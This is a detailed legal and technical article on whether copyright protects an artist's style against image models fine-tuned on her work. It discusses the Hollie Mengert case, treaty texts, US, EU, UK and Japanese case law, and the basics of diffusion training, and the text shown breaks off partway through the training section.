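# Idea and expression in models fine-tuned on one artist's works, and what training-data provenance checks can show

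## What copyright protects and what an artist-specific model is

Copyright protects the particular form an author gives to a work, such as the lines of a drawing or the words of a novel, but leaves its ideas, including themes, techniques, methods and concepts, free for anyone to use. Lawyers call this the idea/expression distinction. Protected expression consists of original, specific choices that others may not copy without permission or a legal exception. An artist's style, meaning the features that recur across her works, is partly a reusable manner that copyright leaves to everyone, but part of it may be protected expression. Which parts are protected has been a practical question since 2022, because anyone with a few dozen of an artist's pictures and a rented graphics processor can train an image generator to imitate her.

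### The Hollie Mengert model

Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, learned in October 2022 that somebody had fine-tuned a model on her work. For *Invasive Diffusion*, Andy Baio (2022) interviewed her and the model's creator, Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada. Kalu, who had not known her work before, trained the model on 32 of her illustrations in about two and a half hours, for less than $2. He released it for anyone to download, and users produced images in the style by including "holliemengert artstyle" in their prompts. When Baio told him that Mengert was unhappy, Kalu took her name out of the model's title and added a note that she had no affiliation with it. The model's page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, carries that note and also gives her name as the phrase to type.

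Kalu built his image generator from Stable Diffusion, which is a base model, meaning a large model that its developers have already trained. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of captioned pictures from the web. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a small, chosen set of examples. When the examples are all one artist's works, they are called the corpus.

Kalu used DreamBooth, a technique Google researchers had announced that August, which can work with as few as three to five images of a person, an object or a style. In its original form, DreamBooth changes the base model's own weights, the numbers it learned in training, so Kalu published a complete new model. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves those weights unchanged and stores a small set of added weights in a separate file, which users load on top of the base model. The Mengert model was therefore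 not a LoRA adapter, though people use adapters for the same purpose.

Mengert told Baio that AI could "kind of mimic brush textures and rendering" and pick up some colours and shapes, but she considered these the most superficial part of her art. She did not find in the outputs the authentic expressions and relatable characters she prides herself on, or the decisions she would have made. It frustrated her that a tool bearing her name did not, in her view, mimic her style.

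In *Elements of Style*, the legal scholar Sobel (2024) compared four of the artist's illustrations with four outputs and found that the compositions were easy to tell apart but the pictures shared an overall aesthetic. This differs a little from the artist's own view that the similarities were mostly on the surface. Sobel and the artist both judged sample pictures by eye, and four outputs cannot show whether the model could also have produced a near copy of one of the 32 originals.

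Kalu believed that nobody can copyright a style and that a court would probably find the training to be fair use, the main general exception in American copyright law. Sobel calls the claim about style a slogan that is "at best, meaningless" and more likely wrong, because some of what people call style is specific enough to protect. The courts' record on this point is mixed.

Mengert had made several of the 32 pictures for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, who own them. She told Baio that she could not have licensed those pictures to Kalu even if he had asked. This matters for consent because the artist whose style a model imitates may not own the copyright in the training pictures, and a corpus by one artist can have many owners.

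### The treaty and statute texts

The Berne Convention, the oldest international copyright treaty, first concluded in 1886, does not state the idea/expression rule in those words. Article 2(1) of *The Berne Convention* (1971), the Paris text now in force, covers "every production in the literary, scientific and artistic domain", whatever the mode or form of its expression, and its examples include drawings, paintings and illustrations. The nearest thing to an exclusion is Article 2(8), which withholds protection from news of the day and from miscellaneous facts that are mere items of press information, but does not mention ideas or methods.

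Officials have nonetheless long read the rule into the Convention. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) administers the Convention, and in WIPO's *Guide to the Berne Convention* (1978), one of its directors, Claude Masouyé, called it "a fundamental point" that copyright does not protect ideas as such. He wrote that a person who makes an idea public cannot stop others from using it without a patent, but does have rights in the words, notes or drawings that express it. Even a preparatory sketch qualifies, because the idea already has "concrete form in lines and colours". Masouyé also gave the example of two painters who paint the same landscape from the same spot. Each has made an original work, and the second painter owes the first nothing. The preface warns that the Guide is not an authentic interpretation of the Convention, so it is good evidence of how the administrators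 understood Berne but weaker evidence of what Berne requires.

The TRIPS Agreement of 1994, the intellectual property treaty that binds members of the World Trade Organization, made the exclusion of ideas explicit. Article 9(1) requires members to comply with the main body of Berne, except its provision on authors' moral rights. Article 9(2) limits copyright to expressions and excludes "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such". Article 2 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996) repeats the rule almost word for word. That treaty is a special agreement under Berne, and its negotiators recorded their understanding that its protection for computer programs, read together with Article 2, is consistent with Berne's own Article 2. They seem to have thought the limit already existed, although their statement concerns only software.

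American law separates ideas from expression in Section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, which denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whether the work describes, explains, illustrates or embodies it. The House committee behind the 1976 Act wrote that the section neither enlarged nor contracted copyright, and that the dichotomy between expression and idea "remains unchanged". American judges apply this statute rather than the Berne Convention directly, because Congress declared in 1988 that the Convention is not self-executing in the United States.

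None of these lists includes the word "style". Anyone who claims that copyright does not protect an artist's style has to argue that the style is a method, a concept or an idea. That is easier to argue for a way of laying on colour, which looks a lot like a procedure, than for a recurring character with a particular face. The words "as such" in the two treaties support this distinction, because they exclude only the idea itself from protection, not a specific drawing that embodies it.

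"Berne-style" copyright can fairly describe a national law that protects works in any form, automatically and without registration, and that protects only expression because TRIPS and the WIPO Copyright Treaty require that limit. The term does not imply that the Berne countries share a test for telling idea from expression. Article 5(2) of *The Berne Convention* leaves the extent of protection to the law of the country where the owner claims it, and TRIPS lets members choose their own method of implementation. Two countries could therefore apply the rule faithfully and still reach different conclusions about the same output of the same model.

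### Baker, Nichols and the missing boundary

The American rule is much older than the statute. In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included blank ruled forms. The system fitted the accounts of a day, a week or a month onto one page or two facing pages. Baker later sold account books that worked on a similar plan, with different columns and headings, and Selden's side sued and won in the lower court. The Supreme Court reversed in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Justice Bradley's opinion separates the book from the art it teaches. Copyright in the book stops others from reprinting the explanation, but anyone may use the system. An exclusive right to the system would have to come from a patent, after an examination of whether the system was new.

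Bradley wrote that a treatise on mixing colours for painting, or on drawing lines to produce the effect of perspective, could have copyright like any other book. But the copyright would give "no exclusive right to the modes of drawing described", even if nobody had known or used them before. If the method cannot be used without drawing diagrams like those in the book, the public may draw them to use the method, but not to publish them in a rival textbook.

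Bradley made an exception for ornamental designs and "pictorial illustrations addressed to the taste", writing that "their form is their essence". Without that exception, an artist's techniques would be plainly free to use, and much of the argument over the Mengert model would be over. A bookkeeping manual teaches readers to keep books, but a picture of a princess exists to be looked at and has no separate art for the public to put to use. Bradley's remarks on illustrations are asides in a case about ledgers, so they don't bind a court dealing with illustrations. They still describe the difficulty fairly, which is that Mengert could not own a way of shading but could own a picture in which the shading is a large part of what there is to see.

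Half a century later, Judge Learned Hand tried to describe the boundary between idea and expression in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*. Nichols had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a play about a Jewish son who secretly marries an Irish Catholic girl, and she sued over *The Cohens and The Kellys*, a film with feuding Jewish and Irish families and another secret marriage. Hand (1930) reasoned that copyright must reach past the literal text, or a plagiarist would escape by making trivial changes, but the problem is how far. As more of a play's incident is left out, the pattern that remains still fits the play but becomes more general, until it is only a statement of what the play is about, or perhaps only its title. Protection must end somewhere in this series, since otherwise the playwright could stop others from using her ideas, but Hand wrote that "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary,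 and nobody ever can."

Hand decided the case anyway. Both works had a quarrel between two fathers, the marriage of their children, the birth of a grandchild and a reconciliation, and he thought that plot too general for copyright to protect. He gave the characters no protection either, because they were stock figures. His rule of thumb was that the less developed a character is, the less copyright protects it. An author could perhaps stop a close imitation of Malvolio, but could not stop others from writing about a vain steward who falls for his mistress. Hand conceded that any line would seem arbitrary, but said courts still had to draw one.

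Hand's series can be applied to a picture. It starts with a finished illustration of a princess in a forest, with every line as the artist drew it. Next is the same princess in the same pose among the same trees, redrawn by someone else. Further along is a princess with the same colouring in a forest with the same lighting, and last is simply a princess in a forest, which nobody owns. But Hand built the series for plays, and it works by removing what happens in them. Removing the princess and the forest from a picture still leaves the brush texture and the palette, which may reappear in the artist's next picture of something else. The series gives little guidance about this remainder, which is the artist's style.

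### Copying in fact and substantial similarity

In *Nichols*, Hand also assumed for the sake of argument that the film-makers had used the play, and still found for them. Whether the defendant drew on the claimant's work at all is a question of fact, called copying in fact. It is separate from the legal question of whether the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe, which is usually called substantial similarity.

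Lawyers often use one name for two requirements, that the defendant copied the work and that the two works are similar in protectable expression. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, called them "distinct concepts". The claim was that "Stairway to Heaven" copied an earlier song, "Taurus". A claimant must prove copying, because a defendant who created the same thing independently has a complete defence. Without direct evidence, the claimant can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share similarities which suggest copying. Those similarities may include elements that copyright does not protect, but only similarity in protectable expression counts towards infringement. The jury in *Skidmore* found that Jimmy Page and Robert Plant had access to "Taurus" before they created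 their song, but that the original elements of "Taurus" were not similar enough to "Stairway to Heaven", so Led Zeppelin won.

The brush textures and colours that Mengert recognised could therefore help to prove that somebody had trained a model on her pictures, but they might be irrelevant when a court decided whether an output infringed copyright.

A provenance check is a way to find out which works a model was trained on, either by reading records or by testing the model itself. It can provide evidence of copying in fact. Mengert did not need one because Kalu had announced what he used to train his model. If a trainer does not disclose this, a reliable positive result would show that he used the claimant's picture, which is better evidence than most claimants get. It would not show how much of the picture's protected expression ended up in any given output.

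Strong proof on the factual question also cannot make up for weakness on the legal one, at least in California. The Ninth Circuit used to apply an "inverse ratio rule", under which a high degree of access lowered the standard of proof for substantial similarity. A good provenance check would have been very valuable under that rule. The court abolished the rule in *Skidmore*, reasoning that it "defies logic".

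A complaint about training differs from one about output because fine-tuning a model requires copying the pictures onto a computer. The negotiators of the WIPO Copyright Treaty agreed that storing a protected work in digital form is a reproduction within the meaning of the Berne Convention. These copies are normally of whole pictures, which leaves little to dispute about substantial similarity, so the main question is whether an exception such as fair use covers them. A provenance check can establish most of what the owner has to prove about the training, but a claim against an output still requires the owner to compare the two pictures and persuade a court that what they share is expression.

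## How courts have treated artistic style

When an output shares only a style with an artist's pictures, an American court has to decide whether that style counts as expression. In *Copyrighting Style*, the legal scholar Buccafusco found federal court opinions about evenly split on this question, though he concedes that it is hard to weigh a Supreme Court opinion against trial-court opinions. Most of the opinions come from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges, so a new case about an image model could go either way.

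### Decisions that treated style as expression

The decision artists cite most is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987). Saul Steinberg drew a *New Yorker* cover showing the world as a self-absorbed Manhattanite might see it. A few city blocks appear in detail, then the Hudson River, then a dull rectangle for the rest of the United States, with Japan, Russia and China tiny on the horizon. Columbia hired an illustrator to model a poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* on this drawing. The poster shows the view in the opposite direction and adds landmarks that Steinberg had not drawn and three of the film's characters.

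Judge Stanton ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He took the idea of the drawing to be a map of the world from an egocentric, short-sighted viewpoint, which anyone could draw. But he called style "one ingredient of 'expression'" and listed features the poster shared with the cover, including the sketchy, whimsical drawing, the spiky lettering, a narrow band of blue wash for the sky and a red band along the horizon. Some of the buildings, cars and signs in one picture could be mistaken for those in the other. Steinberg could not have owned a red horizon or a spiky letter on its own, and Sobel reads the case as protecting the combination.

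Buccafusco points out that Stanton blurred copying in fact with substantial similarity by asking whether an ordinary observer would recognise the poster as taken from Steinberg. People can recognise a source from features that copyright doesn't protect. Stanton also gave weight to the style being one of Steinberg's "hallmarks", which is a fact about Steinberg's reputation and his other drawings. The poster also repeated much more than a style, since it showed the same city from the same high viewpoint, with the same shrinking world beyond the river. *Steinberg* is therefore good authority that style counts when comparing two pictures with similar subjects, but much weaker authority for a claim about style alone.

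Treating style as expression can also help a defendant. In *Kerr v. New Yorker Magazine* (1999), the court, which cited *Steinberg*, compared a sketchy, edgy pen-and-ink figure with one in cool colours and smooth lines, and found them not substantially similar.

In *Chuck Blore v. 20/20 Advertising* (1987), a producer had made a series of television commercials for a newspaper with the actress Deborah Shelton, and an advertising firm then used Shelton in a series for eyewear. The scripts were very different, so the producer based its claim on the rapid editing and the close-ups. The Minnesota court treated the general scheme, a celebrity speaking one-on-one to the viewer about a product, as an idea, but treated the montage style, camera angles, framing, hairstyle, jewellery, make-up and background as expression. Another court might have called many of these technique, because they are choices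 about how to film somebody.

The Ninth Circuit came close to the same position in *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020), although it was ruling on fair use. ComicMix's book sent the crew of *Star Trek* to a planet drawn to look like the illustrations in *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The court rejected the fair use defence. For simplicity, it referred to that book and two other Dr. Seuss titles as "*Go!*", although each has its own copyright. Buccafusco takes this as a sign that the judges were inferring Seuss's style from several works. He also accepts that some of ComicMix's images closely matched particular Seuss drawings in form and content, so the result did not depend on style alone.

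### Decisions that treated style as an idea or a technique

In *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), a dispute over statues of children, an Illinois federal court said that Picasso might have a copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist could paint three women in the Cubist manner as long as they did not substantially copy Picasso's specific expression. The court in *Jewelry 10 v. Elegance Trading* (1991) applied similar reasoning to jewelled pins. It described elements of style or technique as ideas implicit in a work, and gave perspective, impressionism, pointillism and psychedelic colour as examples of what a painter may develop but cannot stop others from using.

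These examples are easy cases because most are movements or broad techniques, and few people would want one painter to own Cubism. In *Williams v. 3DExport* (2020), a Michigan court rejected a claim to own the anime style, which thousands of artists share. Claims are harder to decide when an artist's style is recognisably her own.

In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), the painter Maya Hayuk argued that a Starbucks advertising campaign had taken the "core" of her work. Her paintings arrange many bright colours in overlapping rays and geometric shapes, and the campaign used similar arrangements. Hayuk alleged that an advertising agency working for Starbucks had first asked her to make art for a campaign and that she had declined. She did not claim that any advertisement closely copied a particular painting. The court dismissed the claim because it could not see how taking a core differed from taking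 a style or elements of ideas. It regarded overlapping coloured rays, colours and shapes as concepts or methods that nobody can monopolise.

An earlier case, *Dean v. Cameron* (2014), had the same outcome. Roger Dean, who painted album covers for the rock band Yes, sued the director James Cameron over the landscapes in the film *Avatar*. The court refused to combine Dean's pictures into a single point of comparison when they had little in common beyond style, and required a separate comparison for each work he said Cameron had infringed. A jewellery designer faced the same requirement in *Judith Ripka Designs v. Preville* (1996) after she presented many pieces with the same "look".

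In *Todd v. Montana Silversmiths* (2005), another jewellery case, the designer asked a Colorado court to consider the "creative gestalt" of her work, meaning the effect of the whole rather than its parts. The judge accepted that gestalt is fundamental to art criticism and that her jewellery had an emotional appeal which a list of components could not capture, but he thought the concept too vague to produce predictable law. This objection differs from the one in *Hayuk* because it does not depend on the gestalt being an idea.

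The statement that style is not copyrightable has since appeared in AI cases, most prominently in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a dispute about training a language model on books.

The two groups of decisions differ more in their language than in their results. Steinberg could point to one drawing with the same view of the same city, and Chuck Blore to commercials with the same actress. Hayuk and Dean had a recognisable style across many pictures, but no close match to any one of them. A trial judge could follow both *Steinberg* and *Hayuk* by considering style when comparing two particular works, without treating it as something the artist owns separately. The artist would then have no remedy against most outputs with new subjects and compositions, but would have a fairly good claim when an output also resembles one of her pictures in other ways.

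### Mannion and the trouble with pictures

In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing* (2005), Judge Lewis Kaplan doubted that the idea/expression distinction works for images at all. Coors had considered using a photograph of a young Black man in a white T-shirt and a lot of jewellery for an advertisement. It then had another photographer shoot a similar picture with some details changed. Coors argued that the two photographs shared only the general idea of a man dressed this way.

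Kaplan thought the distinction between idea and expression made sense for writing, because two authors can explain special relativity in their own words and a reader can tell the theory from the explanation. He thought a photograph's idea can't be separated in this way, because viewers will disagree about what idea it conveys, and because an artist's idea is often "to depict a particular subject in a particular way". Critics usually say the line between idea and expression is hard to place, but Kaplan considered it meaningless for pictures and proposed comparing the protected elements of the two photographs directly.

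This account of how people look at pictures is sensible, but it does not say which elements are protected. Kaplan held that a photograph can be original in its rendition, meaning how the photographer shows the subject through choices such as angle, light and exposure. Buccafusco replies that Ansel Adams and Annie Leibovitz each have a characteristic way of using light and angle. If originality lies in how they photograph, a court still has to decide whether they can stop others from photographing that way, which is the question Kaplan wanted to avoid.

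Some judges have made things worse by treating realism as if it were not a style. In *Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange* (1978), a wildlife artist had sold the copyright in his painting of a cardinal and then painted another, similar cardinal. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no infringement. It reasoned that a painting with photographic accuracy has only weak protection because its expression converges with its subject, whereas viewers can more easily separate the subject from the artist's effect in an impressionist work like Monet's. Sobel, following the scholar Rebecca Tushnet, objects that the cardinals were highly stylised, being flat, shadowless and motionless on a white ground, and that viewers have learned to look past those conventions. On the Third Circuit's approach, an artist with an obviously unusual style gets more protection than one whose style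 is so familiar that people don't recognise it as a style.

### Sobel on combinations and bodies of work

Sobel defines style as the cumulative effect of many expressive choices by a particular artist. An artist may own none of these choices individually, but it is settled American law that an original combination of unprotected elements can be protected. The combination is hard to judge. The leading tests for infringement have two stages, one in which experts may break the works into their elements and one in which ordinary observers respond to the whole. A court that breaks a style into its elements is likely to find only techniques that anyone may use, while a court that relies on the overall impression may hold a defendant liable for similarities that copyright does not cover. According to Sobel, image models are built to reproduce exactly the similarities that viewers can see but have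 trouble describing.

The more contentious part of the argument is whether copyright can protect a body of work. Defendants often say that it protects only individual works, and *Hayuk* and *Dean* support them. Sobel answers that courts regularly consider works together when the claim is about fictional characters or a series. In *MGM v. Honda* (1995), a California court blocked a car commercial because its hero resembled James Bond as he had developed over sixteen films. The commercial made small allusions to six Bond films, but the court did not find it substantially similar to any one of them. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Batmobile is protected as a character across comics, television and film. Under its test, a protected character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable wherever it appears and be especially distinctive, but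 it need not always look the same.

Courts have also added up small amounts of copying from across a series. *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998) concerned a quiz book with 643 questions drawn from 84 episodes of the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered all the copying together and rejected the defence that the book had taken only a trivial amount from each episode. A New York trial court did the same with the seven Harry Potter novels in *Warner Bros. v. RDR Books* (2008).

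Sobel also notes that no federal appeals court has issued a precedential opinion endorsing the refusal to combine an artist's works. In *Kroencke v. General Motors*, one of the New York cases, the Second Circuit affirmed the result, but in a summary order that does not bind later courts. The rule against combining works is therefore less secure than its frequent repetition suggests.

Protecting a character such as James Bond is still far from protecting a way of painting. In each case where courts combined works, something specific continued from one work to the next, such as a character, a car or a story. The *RDR* court relied on the Potter novels' single coherent narrative, and the *Castle Rock* court remarked that the quiz book would have had a stronger defence if it had drawn on 84 unrelated programmes. An illustrator's pictures for a dozen clients seem closer to the unrelated programmes.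 An artist who repeatedly draws the same original character has a stronger claim, but it would protect the character rather than her style.

Sobel tests the rule about single works with a hypothetical painter who has made 500 oil paintings and sold them separately. A user asks an image model for a portrait in her style, and no reasonable jury could find the result substantially similar to any one painting. In a second version, the painter has also published all 500 in a book, and the model produces the same image when the user asks for page 501. If a jury could find the image similar to the book as a whole, the image now infringes, although only the packaging has changed. In a third version, the paintings first appear in the book, which makes it harder for a court to deny that the book is a single work. Sobel concludes that courts should ask directly whether the shared features are expression,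 because a rule about single works only encourages owners to package their pictures differently.

The example's most important step is an assumption that a picture could be substantially similar to 500 paintings together while resembling none of them closely enough to infringe. Sobel openly stipulates this and accepts that real users might more often get pictures with only general, non-infringing similarities. The version with previously sold paintings also faces a statutory obstacle. American law limits the copyright in a compilation to what its author newly contributed, so collecting old pictures in a book should not enlarge the rights in them.

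Sobel describes what courts do without recommending it, and thinks *MGM v. Honda* was wrongly decided because the commercial only evoked Bond. This description refutes the claim that style is never protected, but it gives an artist much less reason to expect that a court will protect hers.

### Buccafusco on form and subject

Buccafusco agrees that style is both idea and expression, and that courts will not find a point at which one becomes the other. But he strongly objects to combining an artist's works. If six artists each make one painting, each painting has a zone of protection around it, and the space between the zones is free for others to use. If one artist makes the same six paintings and may claim the style they share, her protection expands to fill that space. Buccafusco argues that who painted them should make no difference, because copyright attaches to works.

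It would also be unclear who owned a right in a body of work. MGM owned sixteen Bond films when it sued Honda, but others owned *Never Say Never Again* and the 1967 *Casino Royale*, so a style common to all of them would have had no clear owner. In *Franklin Mint*, the buyer of one of the cardinal painter's copyrights might have claimed his style against him. The problem would be especially serious for Hollie Mengert, because her clients own some of her pictures.

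Buccafusco also thinks that fame should not widen an artist's rights. He draws on the litigation over Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The trial court favoured Warhol's side partly because the portrait was recognisably a Warhol. The Second Circuit rejected that reasoning because it would create a "celebrity-plagiarist privilege". Buccafusco argues that if a famous style does not excuse copying, it should not give a famous claimant extra protection either. This argument counts against the parts of *Steinberg* and *ComicMix* that stress how recognisable the artist was.

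Buccafusco bases his own proposal on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's view that an artist's style can include what she chooses to depict as well as how she depicts it. He infers that a copyrighted work is a union of form and subject, and that a defendant should be liable only for copying both. He finds support in *Sid & Marty Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), in which the makers of the children's programme *H.R. Pufnstuf* sued over the characters of McDonaldland. The Ninth Circuit required similarity in the general ideas as well as in their expression. It reasoned that neither a painting of a nude nor a statue of a horse could infringe the copyright in a statue of a nude.

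Under this test, Steinberg would still win, because the poster applied a similar form to a similar view of New York. He could not stop someone from drawing Washington or Beijing in the same way. A user who asks a model for the rapper Snoop Dogg in the style of the painter Jean-Michel Basquiat would not infringe, since Basquiat, as far as Buccafusco knows, never painted him. Basquiat did paint his friend Fab 5 Freddy, so a court would compare the form of a generated portrait of him with Basquiat's, and the copyright owner might win or lose. Many satires would not infringe either, because they apply an author's style to a subject the author never treated, so a court would not need to consider fair use.

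The proposal fits most of the decided cases and would be easier to apply to generated images than a search for the artist's core. But courts would still face the problem of abstraction, now in the subject instead of the form, and the test does not settle how broadly to describe a subject. A princess in a forest may count as one subject, or each princess with a different face and dress may count as a new one. In *Krofft*, McDonald's conceded that it had copied the idea of a fantasyland full of diverse characters, and the court found infringement. Buccafusco would find none, because he would describe the subjects more narrowly, as a giant lizard and a man with a cheeseburger for a head.

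For abstract art, Buccafusco drops subject from the test and compares form alone, because a painting by Jackson Pollock, for example, has no subject that one can easily state. An abstract painter would then have one thing fewer to prove than an illustrator. She would still have to match the output to a specific painting, so Hayuk's claim would probably still have failed. No court has adopted the test in full, so someone who relies on a new subject as a complete defence is relying on a scholar's proposal.

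### Whether the law should leave style free

Much of the case for leaving artists free to imitate a style rests on how they learn. Buccafusco imagines a young painter, Leo, who studies at length how an older artist, Frida, renders shadows and sunlight, and then paints his own home town in her manner. Through most of history people encouraged this. Copyright also lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and nobody first checks whether the author's technique was new. If copyright had covered style, the first Impressionist, and then the artist's estate, could have stopped everyone else from using short dabs of bright paint for a century or so. Tushnet would go further and limit copyright in images to exact duplication. Courts would then no longer have to look for expression in style, but artists would have no claim against close imitations.

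The argument for protecting style is that it may be the most personal thing in a picture. Anyone can paint a cathedral, and the light and brushwork may be what make a particular painting of it worth having. A law that protects the layout but not the brushwork protects the less distinctive part. Visual artists can also complain of unequal treatment. Sobel notes that a sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye* can infringe without resembling any single page of the novel, while a court may require a painter to show similarity to one canvas at a time.

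Image models add an argument for protecting style, because they make imitation much faster. Leo needed years of practice to imitate Frida, which limited how many imitators she would face and would probably have changed his own work. Mengert's imitator needed an afternoon. This is a serious reason to think that the old balance no longer protects artists' livelihoods, but a weak reason to reclassify style as expression. A copyright in style would bind not only the model's users but also human imitators like Leo, whom the existing rule was meant to protect. If the harm is competition from quick imitation, a remedy aimed at training or at the use of the artist's name would fit it better.

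Trademark law already offers some protection for artistic style, since it deals with distinctiveness and buyers' confusion about who made a product. In *Romm Art Creations v. Simcha* (1992), a New York court temporarily barred a company from selling pictures in the distinctive manner of another artist's "Women in Cafés" series, reasoning that the look of the series identified its source. A Georgia court took the opposite view in 1998, so this protection is uncertain.

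### Similarity tests in the EU, the UK and Japan

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out its test for infringement in December 2025, in the joined cases *Mio* (C-580/23) and *konektra* (C-795/23), which concerned a dining table and a modular shelving system. A national court must decide whether the defendant has reproduced, in a recognisable way, creative elements of the protected work that reflect the author's free choices and personality. The Court rejected overall visual impression as the measure of infringement, so an artist cannot win merely by showing that two pictures feel alike. Copying one recognisable creative element may be enough, even if the pictures differ as wholes. The Court did not say whether a recurring way of painting eyes, for example, is such an element or a technique.

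EU copyright law also has an exception for pastiche, a word that often means the imitation of a style. In *Pelham II* (C-590/23), a long dispute over a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording, the German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice how far the exception reaches. In a non-binding opinion in June 2025, Advocate General Emiliou proposed that pastiche covers a creation that openly imitates the distinctive aesthetic language of an existing work while differing noticeably from it. An imitator needs the exception only if they have taken something protected by copyright.

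British law can be more favourable to a claim based on how an artist applies paint. In *Designers Guild v. Russell Williams* (2000), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered two fabrics with flowers scattered over stripes. The trial judge had found that the defendant copied, citing similarities such as the rough edges of the brushed stripes, the way the brushstrokes formed the petals, and the blobs of paint at the centres of the flowers. The Lords restored his ruling for the claimant. Flowers on stripes would have been too general to protect, but the defendant had taken a detailed combination that included the brushwork. The Lords also explained that once a claimant has proved copying, the court considers whether the copied features are a substantial part of her work, not how similar the two designs look overall, so adding new material is a poor defence.

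*Designers Guild* still compared one specific fabric design with another, and the two shared a similar layout as well as brushwork. Lord Hoffmann warned that the more abstract and simple a copied idea is, the less likely it is to be a substantial part of the work. An artist who could show only a shared style would therefore have difficulty in London courts as well as in New York ones.

Japan's Supreme Court set out its test for adaptation in 2001, in a case about a book on the folk song "Esashi Oiwake" and a television documentary on the same subject. A later work is an adaptation if it relies on the earlier one and people who encounter it can directly perceive the essential features of the earlier work's expression. Similarity in ideas, facts or unoriginal expression is not enough, and the broadcaster won. The word "directly" is important for a picture in an artist's style, because a viewer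 who is reminded of the artist has not necessarily perceived the essential features of any particular picture. Recognition of the artist would therefore carry less weight than it did in *Steinberg*.

In all three systems, an artist must base her claim on a particular earlier work, and none gives her a right in her style as such. The systems differ in what she must then show. In Britain, a claim based on a partial match with copied brushwork could succeed even if the whole image looks different, and partial copying can also infringe under the European test. In Japan, she would have to show that the essential features of her picture are still recognizable in the output.

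### Disputes over look in 2026

Recent American cases have continued to depend on whether the claimant can identify a specific work. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) reports a ruling on an AI-generated image that Elon Musk displayed at a Tesla promotional event in 2024. Alcon, which owns the film *Blade Runner 2049*, alleges that the image resembles what it calls the film's most recognisable still. The court refused to dismiss the copyright claim, which means only that the claim is plausible enough to proceed, but Alcon had one well-known picture to compare with the output.

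Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) describes a dispute over fantasy novels in which the court ruled for the defendants because the books were alike only in the ways that young-adult romantic fantasies are generally alike. To decide the case on substantial similarity alone, the court assumed that the defendants had access to Lynne Freeman's unpublished manuscript and that the similarities suggested copying.

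The artist Robert Santora designed covers for ten novels by Sandra Brown, and her publisher, Hachette, later replaced the covers. Santora claimed that Hachette had used AI to derive the new ones from his art, as Weld (2025) reported in *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*. In July 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed the claims because Santora had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

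The case is less about AI than the headlines suggest. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) notes that the original complaint mentioned AI only once, as an example of a technique Hachette might have used, and that Hachette said its own designers had made the covers. The judge did not need to decide who or what had made them. Romance covers also share many conventions. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* lists dramatic lighting, striking couples, flowing fabrics and bold typography. When two covers share these features, the resemblance may come from the genre, and Santora would not own the features even if a designer had copied them from him.

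A larger dispute about look is still open. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stability AI and others in a California federal court in July 2026 (*Complaint for Copyright Infringement*, 2026). The suit concerns about 104,000 of its pictures, which EVOX says were in the datasets used to train Stable Diffusion. On 12 October, Stability AI, Runway AI and DeviantArt each asked the court to dismiss the case. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability argues that EVOX's claim about outputs is an attempt to protect a photographic "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting.

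Both sides can cite *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California court. The Ninth Circuit held that a photographer's choices of pose, lighting and camera angle can be protected in combination. But it also held that Nike's photograph of Michael Jordan leaping towards a basket did not infringe an earlier one with the same basic pose, because Nike's photographer had made his own choices about the details. A white background and even lighting are ordinary ways to show a product clearly, so EVOX's combination may have little originality to protect. Using the same look in 104,000 photographs does not make it more original. EVOX would have a much stronger claim if it could show that an output matches one of its photographs in the details as well as the general look. The court has scheduled a hearing on the motions for 11 January 2027.

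## What a LoRA adapter learns from one artist's works

In objecting to protection for a photographic "look", Stability AI assumes that someone can separate the look from the photographs. Courts try to do this by comparing works, but no part of training an image model does. Developers train the model only to remove noise from pictures, and anything that recurs in an artist's work can help it do so, whether or not copyright protects it.

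### Training a model to remove noise

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, developers take a captioned picture and use an encoder to compress it into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, z₀. They pick a step t at random and mix in a matching amount of random noise, ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t is close to 1 at the first step, where the picture is almost clean, and close to 0 at the last, where the picture is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption, c, and predicts the noise. The training program compares this prediction with the noise it added, adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with another picture. To generate an image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

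Tang, Krinsky and Bharati (2025), in *StyleProtect*, write the quantity that training minimises, called the loss, as

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

Here ε_θ is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over pictures, captions, steps and noise. The loss is the average squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise.

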